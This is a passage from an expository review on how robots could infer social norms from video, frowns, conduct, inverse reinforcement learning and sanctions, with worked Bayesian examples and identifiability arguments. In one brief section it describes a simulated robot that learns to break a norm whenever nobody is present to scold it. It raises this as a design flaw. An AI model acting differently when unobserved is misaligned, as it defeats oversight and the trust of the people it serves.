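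The experiment by Rezaei and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that language is fundamentally limited in capturing things like spatial relationships and visible emotions. It tested one model's summaries, and a good observer with more space could have written better ones. The two benchmarks together suggest that text can convey what a scene shows about a norm if the writer already knows what is relevant. Mangla's written descriptions of callers' voices worked well for much the same reason. A robot that has to write its own descriptions also has to work out what is relevant.

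A transcript leaves out more than a description does. *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) compared video with transcripts, using 943 questions about the intentions, emotions and relationships of people in one-minute clips. The questions are not about norms, and the models again got no sound. Qwen2-7B, which handles only text, answered 64.6% correctly from the transcript. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model built on it, got 65.3% from the video alone and 72.0% from both, so each source seems to have contained information that the other lacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro depended less on the transcript, scoring 79.2% from the video alone and 82.1% from both, close to the roughly 85% that people achieve.

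### Is reasoning the main obstacle?

Rezaei et al. and Yerukola et al. both conclude that models fail mainly because they reason badly about norms, and only secondarily because they misperceive the scene. If they are right, better cameras and image encoders would do little to help the robot in the corridor. It would need more knowledge of norms or a better ability to apply the knowledge it has.

Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and classified the errors. More than 70% were errors about norms, in which the model misjudged which actions were sensible or gave priority to the wrong norm. Fewer than 25% were errors of perception. Giving priority to the wrong norm made up a larger share of errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for GPT-4o, and a still larger share for people. The researchers infer that more capable models struggle more with conflicting norms,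 but the share would also rise if those models made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

The classification of errors depends on where the line is drawn between perception and reasoning. EgoNormia counts misinterpreting the situation as a failure of reasoning. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and offered to support a lift that wasn't happening. The offer was reasonable given that mistake. Cho and colleagues found that in most of Gemini's errors on mimed actions, it had already described the movement wrongly. Mime requires more perception and less judgement than EgoNormia does, but Cho and colleagues' classification would have put a mistake like the leg press among these errors of description.

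Other results in the paper also suggest that perception matters more than the classification implies. The models did worst on politeness and communication, which the researchers attribute partly to cues in body language and facial expressions that are hard to make out. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose by 13 points when the original video was replaced with a grid of frames, a change that can't have taught the model anything about norms. That gain was larger than the one GPT-4o got from precedents.

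The argument from NormViz is more direct. GPT-5.2 still fails on more than half of the pairs when it has an accurate description, so misreading images can't be the only cause. This is convincing, but showing that reasoning is the *larger* problem would require knowing how high a score is possible. Replacing the images with descriptions added 22.6 points. If people could get every pair right, another 54.7 points would remain to be attributed to reasoning, but if they could get only 72%, the remainder would be about 27 points, not much more than the effect of the images.

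Some of the remaining errors may not be errors of reasoning either. A model might lack the information that upright chopsticks are offensive in Japan. It might also have that information but differ from the annotators on whether some other use of chopsticks is "meaningful" or "neutral". Most of the pairs depend on that distinction, which is vaguer than the one between acceptable and offensive behaviour.

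To check for leakage between training and test, Yerukola and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models on new images of the same customs as the test. The smaller model got 23.9% of pairs right, compared with 23.2% after equivalent training on other customs, and the larger one got 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. If the models had failed mainly because they didn't know particular customs, teaching them those customs should have helped much more. Either the models couldn't recognise the customs in the test images, or this kind of training doesn't teach customs effectively.

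Whether perception or judgement is the bigger problem also seems to depend on the norm. The Otago models answered nearly every question about littering and queues correctly when they read what had happened in a story, but they scored about 12 points lower when they had to work it out from pictures. For norms this familiar, perception looks like the bigger problem. Judgement probably matters more for local customs and for conflicts such as the one in the mud. Most of the norms a delivery robot needs in an office are familiar ones like queuing, so improving its perception could still help considerably.

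### Observers and participants

Developers often give models descriptions instead of images or sound. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 176 papers on systems that use a language model to interpret people's behaviour from video or audio. In 77 of them, the language model received only text, because other software had converted the recordings into transcripts, captions or labels. Liu and colleagues warn that this conversion can lose gaze, timing and tone of voice. The developers of such a system are in the same position as the EgoNormia team, because the software writes captions without information about which glance or pause will matter.

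The review also classified what the systems do in a social situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much of the classifying, and people checked and corrected its work.

| Role of the system | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Observer, which interprets other people's behaviour, often from recordings | 57.4% |
| Passive responder, which answers when someone addresses it | 22.7% |
| Active participant, which can steer the interaction, give instructions or set goals | 19.9% |

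Only 8.5% of the papers deal with behaviour over a longer period, such as weeks, while nearly all analyse single moments or short episodes. A robot would have to remember a colleague from one day to the next to learn whether the colleague stops frowning when it takes another route.

The benchmarks in this section also treat models as observers. Even in EgoNormia, where a model chooses the wearer's next action, it gets no feedback on how the hiking partner would have reacted.

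## How a system could infer a norm from reactions and conduct

Unlike a model answering benchmark questions, a robot working in an office finds out how people respond to what it does. Suppose it drives between two people who are talking and detects a frown. People frown for many reasons, so the robot has to work out how strong this evidence is for a norm that robots should go round conversations. It can also watch how people walk down the corridor, which provides evidence without annoying anyone.

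### From a frown to a probability

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the probability of a norm after a cue:

P(norm | cue) ∝ P(norm) × P(cue | norm)

P(norm) is the prior, the probability the robot assigns to the norm before it detects the cue. P(cue | norm) is the probability of the cue if the norm holds, and P(norm | cue) is the probability of the norm after the robot detects the cue. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot does the same calculation for the case where the norm does not hold, then scales the two results to add up to 1.

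As an invented example, suppose the prior probability that the norm holds is 0.3. If it holds, someone frowns with probability 0.6 when the robot drives through. If it doesn't, they frown with probability 0.15, perhaps because they are concentrating. A frown is therefore four times as likely if the norm holds as if it doesn't.

Norm: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

No norm: 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105

P(norm | frown) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.105) = 0.63

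If the other person frowns too, and the two frowns are independent, the robot repeats the calculation with 0.63 as the prior and gets 0.87. If nobody frowns, the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.17. The drop would be much smaller in an office where people hide their disapproval. If people there frowned with probability 0.2 even when the norm held, a calm face would lower the probability only to 0.29.

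The system's conclusion depends as much on the prior probability that a norm exists as on the frown. One frown would raise a prior of 0.6 to 0.86, but a prior of 0.05 to only 0.17. The three-year-olds who inferred a norm from a single deliberate action behaved like learners with a high prior. A robot could get its prior from a language model.

So far the robot has detected every frown correctly. Suppose instead that its cue reader is right only 70% of the time either way, so it misses 30% of real frowns and reports a frown in 30% of cases where there was none. The probability of a reported frown is then

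0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if the norm holds, and

0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.36 if it doesn't.

A reported frown is only 1.5 times as likely if the norm holds as if it doesn't, so one report raises the norm's probability from 0.3 to 0.39. The robot would need seven independent reports to learn as much as it did from two certain frowns. Assuming 70% accuracy is not especially pessimistic, since Gemini was less accurate than that when describing the café clips triggered by a gaze shift. Reports of tone of voice would need a similar discount, because many audio models make little use of tone.

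### Two frowns with one cause

The figure of 0.87 assumes that the two frowns are independent once we know whether the norm holds, so that one person's frown doesn't change the probability that the other will frown. A door that slams just as the robot passes would break this assumption, because it could make both people frown. So would a second person who frowns only because the first one did. If the second frown were certain to follow the first whether or not there was a norm, it would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 0.63.

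Personal dislike is a more common shared cause. The person who frowned may dislike having robots nearby. We can split the 0.7 for "no norm" into 0.1 for people who dislike robots and 0.6 for people who don't. Suppose that, when there is no norm, someone who dislikes robots frowns with probability 0.6 and someone who doesn't frowns with probability 0.075. The overall probability of a frown when there is no norm is then still 0.15.

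One frown gives the norm a probability of 0.63, as before. A second frown from the same person the next day raises it only to 0.73, and further frowns from that person can never raise it above 0.75, because the norm and the dislike predict those frowns equally well and the norm started out three times as probable. If the second frown came from a different colleague instead, the probability would rise to 0.87. A robot trying to learn a norm therefore learns more from a few reactions by different people than from many by one person.

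The same applies to several cues from one person at one moment. The frown and the step back may both come from the same fright, so the robot shouldn't multiply their effects as if two people had complained.

### Reactions as choices

The robot also needs a source for figures like 0.6 and 0.15. One option is a model of why people react. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model by Jeon and colleagues called reward-rational implicit choice. It treats every kind of feedback, from a demonstration to a correction, as a choice from a set of options. If people usually but not always choose what suits them best, a common formula for their choices is

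P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′, θ)).

- c is the reaction the person chose, such as frowning.
- θ is a hypothesis about what the person wants, such as "robots should go round me".
- r(c, θ) is the reward, a number for how well reaction c serves the person if θ is true.
- β is zero or more, and measures how consistently people choose the option with the higher reward.
- exp is the exponential function, and Σ adds up the results for every option c′ that the person had, including c.

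The probability of a reaction is therefore proportional to the exponential of its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call someone who chooses actions this way "noisily expert".

Suppose the person in the corridor can either frown or keep a neutral face, and β is 1. If the person wants robots to go round and frowning is worth 0.41 more than a neutral face, the formula gives a frown a probability of 0.6. If the person doesn't mind and frowning is worth 1.73 less, the probability is 0.15. With β at 2, these probabilities would become 0.69 and 0.03, so a frown would be about 23 times as likely if the person minded. With β at 0, people would react at random and the robot would learn nothing from a frown. If an engineer overestimates β, the robot will therefore infer more from each reaction than the evidence supports.

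The formula fits a deliberate frown better than a startled one, because people don't choose to be startled. It also covers only what one person wants, so the robot would need to combine several people's reactions to infer a norm.

### Learning what reactions mean

If developers measure how people react to events whose value is already known, a robot does not have to assume why people frown. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment that did this with facial expressions and head movements. Implicit feedback means reactions people show without intending to instruct the system.

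In one method, a system first learns to map people's reactions to rewards, then uses that mapping to learn a task whose rewards it isn't given.

For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated bus drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the bus's score. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and didn't ask them to teach the bus anything.

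Before training a system, six of the authors tried the task themselves. They watched the recorded faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. Their rankings averaged 0.21 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for the reverse order. Five of the six did better than chance, but only one, who scored 0.57, did clearly better. The faces evidently contained information about the objects' value, but most observers had trouble extracting it.

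The system measured facial muscle movements and head motion in each video frame. A neural network used the measurements from shortly before and after each event, because people sometimes anticipate an event and sometimes react late. It estimated the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. To rank the objects, the researchers gave every possible ranking the same initial probability and used Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with each reaction. On episodes the network had not trained on, the inferred rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024).

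They then tested two versions of the second stage:

- **Learning live.** Ten new people each watched the bus while it updated its ranking from their faces and changed its driving accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a bus driving at random would have. In seven, it ended up assigning the highest probability to rankings that lead to the best driving.
- **A different task.** Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put cans, and nothing else, in a recycling bin. The researchers adapted the mapping from the bus game to score how positive people's reactions were. When they averaged the scores across viewers and ranked eight of the arm's movements, the ranking agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

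The mapping could transfer because it used only the viewer's reaction, with no information about the bus or the grid. A robot could therefore use the same mapping to learn norms in the corridor and the canteen, but it would need another component to work out what the person was reacting to. This was easy in the experiment, where the viewers sat in an isolated room with little to look at except the bus. It would be harder in an office, where people mostly react to their own work and to each other.

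The first stage also needs events with known values, which are easy to create with points and payments. To learn norms the same way, researchers would have to stage a range of violations and know in each case that the people watching shared the norm. People who know that a system adapts to their facial expressions can also exploit it. Cui and colleagues give the example of someone manipulating a hospital robot that has to get through busy walkways without disrupting them.

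### Preferences and errors

Money gave the viewers of the bus a clear common goal, but participants in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences for Their Behavior* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had no such incentive. The study used webcam recordings of 194 people playing two rounds of the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one round, the partner came over to help while there were still enemies on its own side of the screen. In the other, it came only after destroying them all. Late help was preferred by 60% of the players and early help by 26%, while 14% had no preference.

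The researchers trained four kinds of simple classifier to predict these answers. The table gives the best F1 score for each, averaged over the three answers. Always predicting the most common answer would score 0.25, and guessing at random in proportion to how often each answer occurred would score about 0.33.

| Classifier | Questionnaire only | Questionnaire and nonverbal cues |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
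| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Adding information about what happened in the game raised the best score to 0.60, which supports the view that reactions are easier to interpret in context.

These gains are small, and some of them may be luck. Each figure is the best of several versions, and the researchers tried many more versions with nonverbal cues, which gave them more chances of a high score. The questionnaire asked players how much they liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying it was, which is far more information than an office robot would have. The comparison doesn't show how well nonverbal cues would work alone. Candon and colleagues also point out that a cue that looks positive can be misleading, because people sometimes smile when a robot makes a mistake.

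A more modest aim is to detect from people's reactions that something has gone wrong, which is the task in the ERR@HRI competitions. The *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) gave teams a dataset for detecting robot failures, with facial expressions, speech and body language as possible cues. The *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) covered mistakes in conversation. Nine teams registered, but only two submitted models to each part of the competition. Both beat the organisers' baseline, but so few entries are a weak test of what is possible.

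The *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) added the task of anticipating errors before they fully happen. This would help with norms, because a robot that notices someone tensing up could stop before it drives between two people. The challenge defines an error as a deviation from expected or intended behaviour, which includes social missteps, such as interrupting someone, and functional failures, such as a navigation mistake. A detector trained on both could alert the robot to a problem, but the robot would still have to work out whether it had broken a norm or just taken a wrong turning.

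*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) converted people's brain signals, rather than their facial expressions, into rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned much better than with sparse rewards, which give feedback only occasionally, and about as well as with dense rewards, which give frequent feedback but usually have to be designed by hand. People probably have less control over brain signals than over a polite smile. But few people would wear the necessary equipment at work, and the experiment tested how well the arm did a task, not whether it could learn norms.

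### Learning from conduct

A robot that learns from reactions has to do something objectionable before it can learn that people object. It can avoid this by learning instead from what people do. If they regularly take four extra seconds to walk round a conversation, not interrupting is apparently worth at least four seconds to them.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference systematic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. The inverse method infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Many reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, so the method needs further assumptions to choose among them.

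Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two other flaws in simply observing people and adopting the reward function that fits. First, a robot that watches people make coffee in the morning might try to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring them coffee. This is easily fixed by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own. Second, the method assumes people behave as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

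Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at the start. Both gain when the robot learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn it.

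In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The reward for making p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, so a θ above 0.5 means the person prefers paperclips. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Someone acting only for their own immediate benefit would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would infer that they want both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would give up 0.04 on their own turn and gain 3.2 on the robot's.

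People also adjust their reactions in order to teach, as visitors to the café did when they gave the robot bin a second, more obvious dismissive look. A robot that treated this look as spontaneous might conclude that the person had become much angrier, when they may only have been making themselves clear.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the best strategy can depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's probabilities for θ. The robot doesn't need to remember every frown, as long as it has updated its probabilities correctly. But their game has one person whose wishes never change, and they leave the case of several people with competing goals to future work. A norm belongs to a group, whose members may want different things and change their minds.

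### Altruism in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether agents can learn different levels of altruism from different cultural groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each controlled a chef in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked and had a minute per round to deliver as many onion soups as possible.

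A second chef had to walk further for onions and called for help. The players thought another person might be controlling this chef, but it was a program. The players could leave an onion for the chef on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup.

The researchers trained one agent on each group's moves from the first round, using the stretches of play from picking up an onion to putting it down. People shared the onion in 476 of the 2,958 stretches. The learning worked roughly as follows:

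1. Start with a provisional reward function, which calculates a reward from 18 numbers describing the game, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef has an onion.
2. Train an agent to earn as much of that reward as possible.
3. Compare how often the agent and the people reached each state of the game.
4. Raise the reward for states that people reached more often than the agent, lower it for the others, and repeat.

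The table shows how much people shared and how much each agent learned to value the other chef having an onion, on a scale where an onion in its own pot is worth 1.

| | Latino players | White players |
|---|---|---|
| Onions shared per soup delivered | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Learned value of the other chef having an onion | 0.27 | 0.08 |

When the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways, the agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more in every version. They then tested the agents in a game where an agent could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent with the values learned from Latino players donated more.

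The second transfer is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" should count as "the other agent has the resource", and carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. It is therefore unsurprising that the agent with the higher value donated more. They also had no people play the donation game, so they couldn't check whether the two groups differ there.

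The agents learned something about average behaviour, but the groups overlap a great deal. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. A robot that assumed a Latino colleague wanted more help than a White one would often be wrong. The groups also differed in their share of women (78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players), and sharing varied with gender too. A minute of kind treatment was enough to change players' conduct, as those who received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third.

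A difference in sharing also does not establish a difference in norms. The study recorded what players did, not whether they thought others should do the same, and nobody could praise or scold anyone. Its evidence consists entirely of game moves, with no gesture or tone of voice, so it supports the idea that a system can learn values from conduct in a particular group, but not the information claim about nonverbal cues.

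People also weigh several values at once. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent this by splitting the reward into parts:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Each R measures how well an action serves one value, and each w is the weight a particular agent gives that value. The method tries to learn both R and w from observed behaviour and from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. Separating values from their weights is closer to how people disagree, since two colleagues can agree on what counts as courteous and what counts as quick but give courtesy and speed different weights.

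They evaluate it in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in a road network, where correlations between values make the weights harder to learn. For example, if the quickest route is always the cheapest, an observer can't tell from a driver's choice which of the two mattered. A robot would have the same difficulty in an office where the polite route round a conversation is also the shortest.

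### Learning from sanctions in simulation

In a simulation, the programmer controls who sanctions whom and how often, which makes it possible to separate learning a norm from learning to avoid punishment. Suppose a simulated robot gains 1 point for the time it saves by driving between two people, and loses 5 points if somebody scolds it. It keeps an estimate, Q, of what the shortcut is worth and updates it after each attempt by a standard rule of reinforcement learning:

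new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. With α at 0.1 and Q starting at 0, an attempt that nobody objects to raises Q to 0.1. If someone scolds the robot on the next attempt, r is 1 − 5 = −4 and Q falls to −0.31. If going round has a value of 0 and the robot always picks the option with the higher value, it now goes round.

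A robot that stops taking a shortcut after a single scolding may never find out whether the scolding reflected a norm or one person's bad mood. If it kept trying the shortcut, it would learn how often people enforce the norm. With a reward of 1 for the shortcut and a penalty of 5 for each scolding, the shortcut is worth 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 on average in an office where people scold the robot 30% of the time, so it would respect the norm there. In an office where they scold it 10% of the time, the shortcut is worth 1 − 5 × 0.1 = +0.5, so the robot would break the norm, although the people in both offices might disapprove equally. It would also learn to take the shortcut whenever nobody was there to scold it.

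A better design would have the robot predict which actions people sanction, and learn from scoldings aimed at others as well as at itself. If people scold a colleague, another robot and a visitor for the same thing, personal dislike becomes a less likely explanation, and the robot can learn the norm without breaking it. But it would have to recognise who is scolding whom and for what, and the models in the Otago study had most trouble with stories in which one bystander punished another. Even then, predicting sanctions only lets the robot recognise the norm. To acquire it, the robot would also need a reason to comply that still applies when no people are present.

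### Learning where to drive

Robots can also learn spatial norms from examples of people steering them considerately. Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAIN*, trained a system on about 12,000 samples from robots that human operators had steered among pedestrians. These samples show considerate behaviour by a robot, which footage of people walking does not.

A "teacher" neural network received camera images, the robot's recent path and the positions of people's heads, torsos, arms and legs, and learned to predict the path the operator chose. A smaller "student" network then learned to produce the same paths and similar internal representations from the camera images and the destination alone, so that it could run on a robot with limited computing power.

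The researchers tested the system on about 2,000 new samples from a different robot. It predicted the next three seconds of the operator's path, and the table shows how far its predictions were from the actual path.

| System | Average error | Error after three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN | 0.578 m | 1.064 m |
| HUMAIN, with a teacher that had no body positions | 0.585 m | 1.078 m |
| GNM, the best earlier system | 0.753 m | 1.254 m |
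| A system that predicts people's paths, then plans around them | 0.891 m | 1.886 m |

HUMAIN did clearly better than the earlier systems, but body positions accounted for only 7 millimetres of the improvement in average error. The student's images still showed people's bodies, so this doesn't mean body language is useless for navigation. Some of HUMAIN's advantage over GNM came from receiving its destination as exact coordinates, while GNM received a picture of the goal, which can be ambiguous.

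The error also measures how closely a system matches the operators' habits rather than how considerate it is. If the operator passed a group on the left, a system that passed just as considerately on the right would score badly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that these habits may reflect personal preferences. In trials on a real robot, HUMAIN gave way to approaching people earlier than the other systems did, but the researchers don't consider it reliable enough for general use.

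Whether a robot learns a norm from paths or from frowns, it has to turn the result into movement. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, describe planners that choose the path with the lowest total cost. The main part of that cost is

λ_g C_goal + λ_o C_obstacle + λ_s C_social,

where the three C terms measure poor progress towards the goal, the risk of a collision and socially inappropriate movement. Each λ is the weight of the term that follows it. A norm can enter this sum as a social cost, which other considerations can outweigh, or as a hard limit that the path must never violate, such as a minimum distance from people.

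If the robot treats breaking the norm as a penalty, it can act on the probability that the norm holds. Suppose going round a conversation adds 4 seconds, and driving through it would be as bad as a 10-second delay if the norm holds and harmless if it doesn't. The expected penalty for driving through is then 10 seconds times the probability that the norm holds. After one certain frown, this is 6.3 seconds, so the robot should go round next time. After one frown reported by the unreliable cue reader, it is 3.9 seconds, so the robot should drive through again. If the robot is carrying a defibrillator, a 4-second delay is far worse, and it should drive through in either case.

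The robot will usually have to wait until next time to apply what it has learned. According to Cai and colleagues, a vision-language model can take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to respond, while the robot's steering controller commonly has to update at least ten times a second. The controller therefore keeps using the most recent costs until the model supplies new ones. By the time the model has interpreted the frown, the robot may already have passed the two people.

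## Where inferring values from behaviour breaks down

Every method in the previous section relies on an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their behaviour. In the corridor example, the assumption was that people are more likely to frown if they object to what the robot did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation could establish an assumption of this kind, however obvious it seems.

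### Three explanations of the same behaviour

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes the person's habits, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer knows only a person's policy π, and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so more data would not remove the difficulty.

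Suppose a colleague called Ana always walks round conversations. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for going round | Reward for walking through | How Ana chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes round whatever the rewards are |

All three explanations predict that Ana will go round every time, so watching her for another year can't rule any of them out. But a robot that is supposed to serve her wishes should go round conversations if she is rational and drive through them if she is perverse. If she is indifferent, it can do either.

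The same construction works for any behaviour. An observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, reverse the signs of those rewards, or set them all to zero. Every possible reward function fits the behaviour if the observer combines it with a suitable planner. Even the rational explanation in the table is suspect, because it does not allow for mistakes. If Ana once walked through a conversation while reading her phone, this explanation would imply that she wanted to walk through it.

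### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function.
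2. Once a program can reproduce the behaviour, a few more lines turn it into the rational, the perverse or the indifferent explanation.
3. Each of these three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits.
4. A realistic explanation is probably much longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

They illustrate the last step with anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

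Step 4 is a conjecture, but one of the main problems doesn't depend on it. Whatever the realistic explanation is, an observer can reverse both the rewards and the way the planner responds to them. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as long. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The argument has a gap, because two explanations that are "about as long" can still differ greatly in probability. A common way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the reversed explanation were always ten bits longer, it would be about a thousand times less likely than the sensible one. However, the lengths depend on the programming language, and the sensible explanation is not guaranteed to be the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result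 to "reasonable" languages, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

Economists have a related difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal only how much more one action is worth than another. From the model in the previous section, the robot could learn that frowning was worth 0.41 more to someone than keeping a neutral face, but not how good or bad the situation was for them overall. To work out the reward for each action, economists can assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions, and that the reward for one action in each situation is already known.

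### Does another channel help?

The perverse explanation sounds absurd for Ana, but some of the alternatives are realistic for a frown. A person may frown by reflex whenever a large object moves nearby, which resembles the indifferent explanation because the frown doesn't serve any wish. The person may also have been surprised, or may dislike robots wherever the robots drive.

Suppose after one frown the robot assigns a probability of 0.40 to a broken norm, 0.30 to surprise and 0.30 to dislike of robots. It then detects a sharp tone of voice, followed by a glance at the free strip of floor along the wall. The figures below are invented, and we assume that the cues are independent once we know the right explanation.

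| | Broken norm | Surprise | Dislike of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the frown | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| How likely a sharp tone is | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the frown and the tone | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| How likely a glance at the free floor is | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after all three cues | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The tone nearly rules out surprise, but the odds between a norm and dislike stay at 4 to 3, because both explanations predict a sharp tone equally well. Even a hundred more cues like that from faces, voices and posture could not raise the probability of a norm above 4/7, or about 0.57. The glance does separate the two, because people who want the robot to go round are more likely to look at where it should have gone. So another channel helps only if it contains cues that the rival explanations predict differently.

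*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose the robot should go round people if there is a norm but stay out of the corridor if they dislike robots, and both explanations predict the same observations. The robot will then go round with the same probability, q, in either case. It is right with probability q if there is a norm, and at most 1 − q if there is only dislike. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one case the robot is wrong at least half the time, no matter how many recordings it has.

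The proof covers only passive observation. The robot could break the tie by asking, or by going round next time, since someone who dislikes robots would probably still frown. But neither would solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a policy already includes how the person would respond to every experiment and every question. A perverse colleague who secretly wanted the robot to drive through would still ask it to go round. The robot can dismiss this possibility only by assuming that people's answers usually express what they want.

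### The assumptions people share

People manage to infer one another's values despite the same problem. Ana's colleagues can't directly observe her reward function, yet they would agree that she is being considerate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't justify these assumptions, so developers would have to build them into a machine.

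A more optimistic reply is that values fit together, so an observer can infer many of them from a few. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), someone sees Miriam getting a flu shot, infers that she values being vaccinated, and from that infers that she values not having the flu. A robot that reasoned like this wouldn't need to see people frown in every situation. Once it had learned that people dislike interruptions, it could work out that it shouldn't play its warning sound during a meeting.

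However, inferring values from behaviour assumes that people choose suitable means to their ends. If Miriam chose means that defeated her ends, she would get vaccinated because she wanted the flu, and an observer could reverse her other values to match. The example shows that a learner can infer a lot with one good assumption, but not how to do so without it. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims to recover the values behind people's choices in fine detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty, but its model also has to specify how values lead to choices.

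*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two main ways to build in such assumptions. Engineers can add details to the model of behaviour by hand, for instance that a startled person frowns briefly and then relaxes. Or a system can learn the model from data, as Cui and colleagues' system did from viewers' reactions to a simulated bus. But that experiment still relied on the assumption that the viewers wanted the money they would earn if the bus did well.

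A language model could be another source, since the text it learned from is full of people interpreting each other's motives ("he didn't mean it like that"). The developer would then be assuming that these interpretations are mostly right, and they vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

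Roughly correct assumptions aren't enough either. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can have very large effects on the inferred reward function. One likely error is to treat people as experienced when they are still learning. In the first week, someone may jump aside for the robot because they don't know that it brakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that some methods for inferring what such a person wants work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

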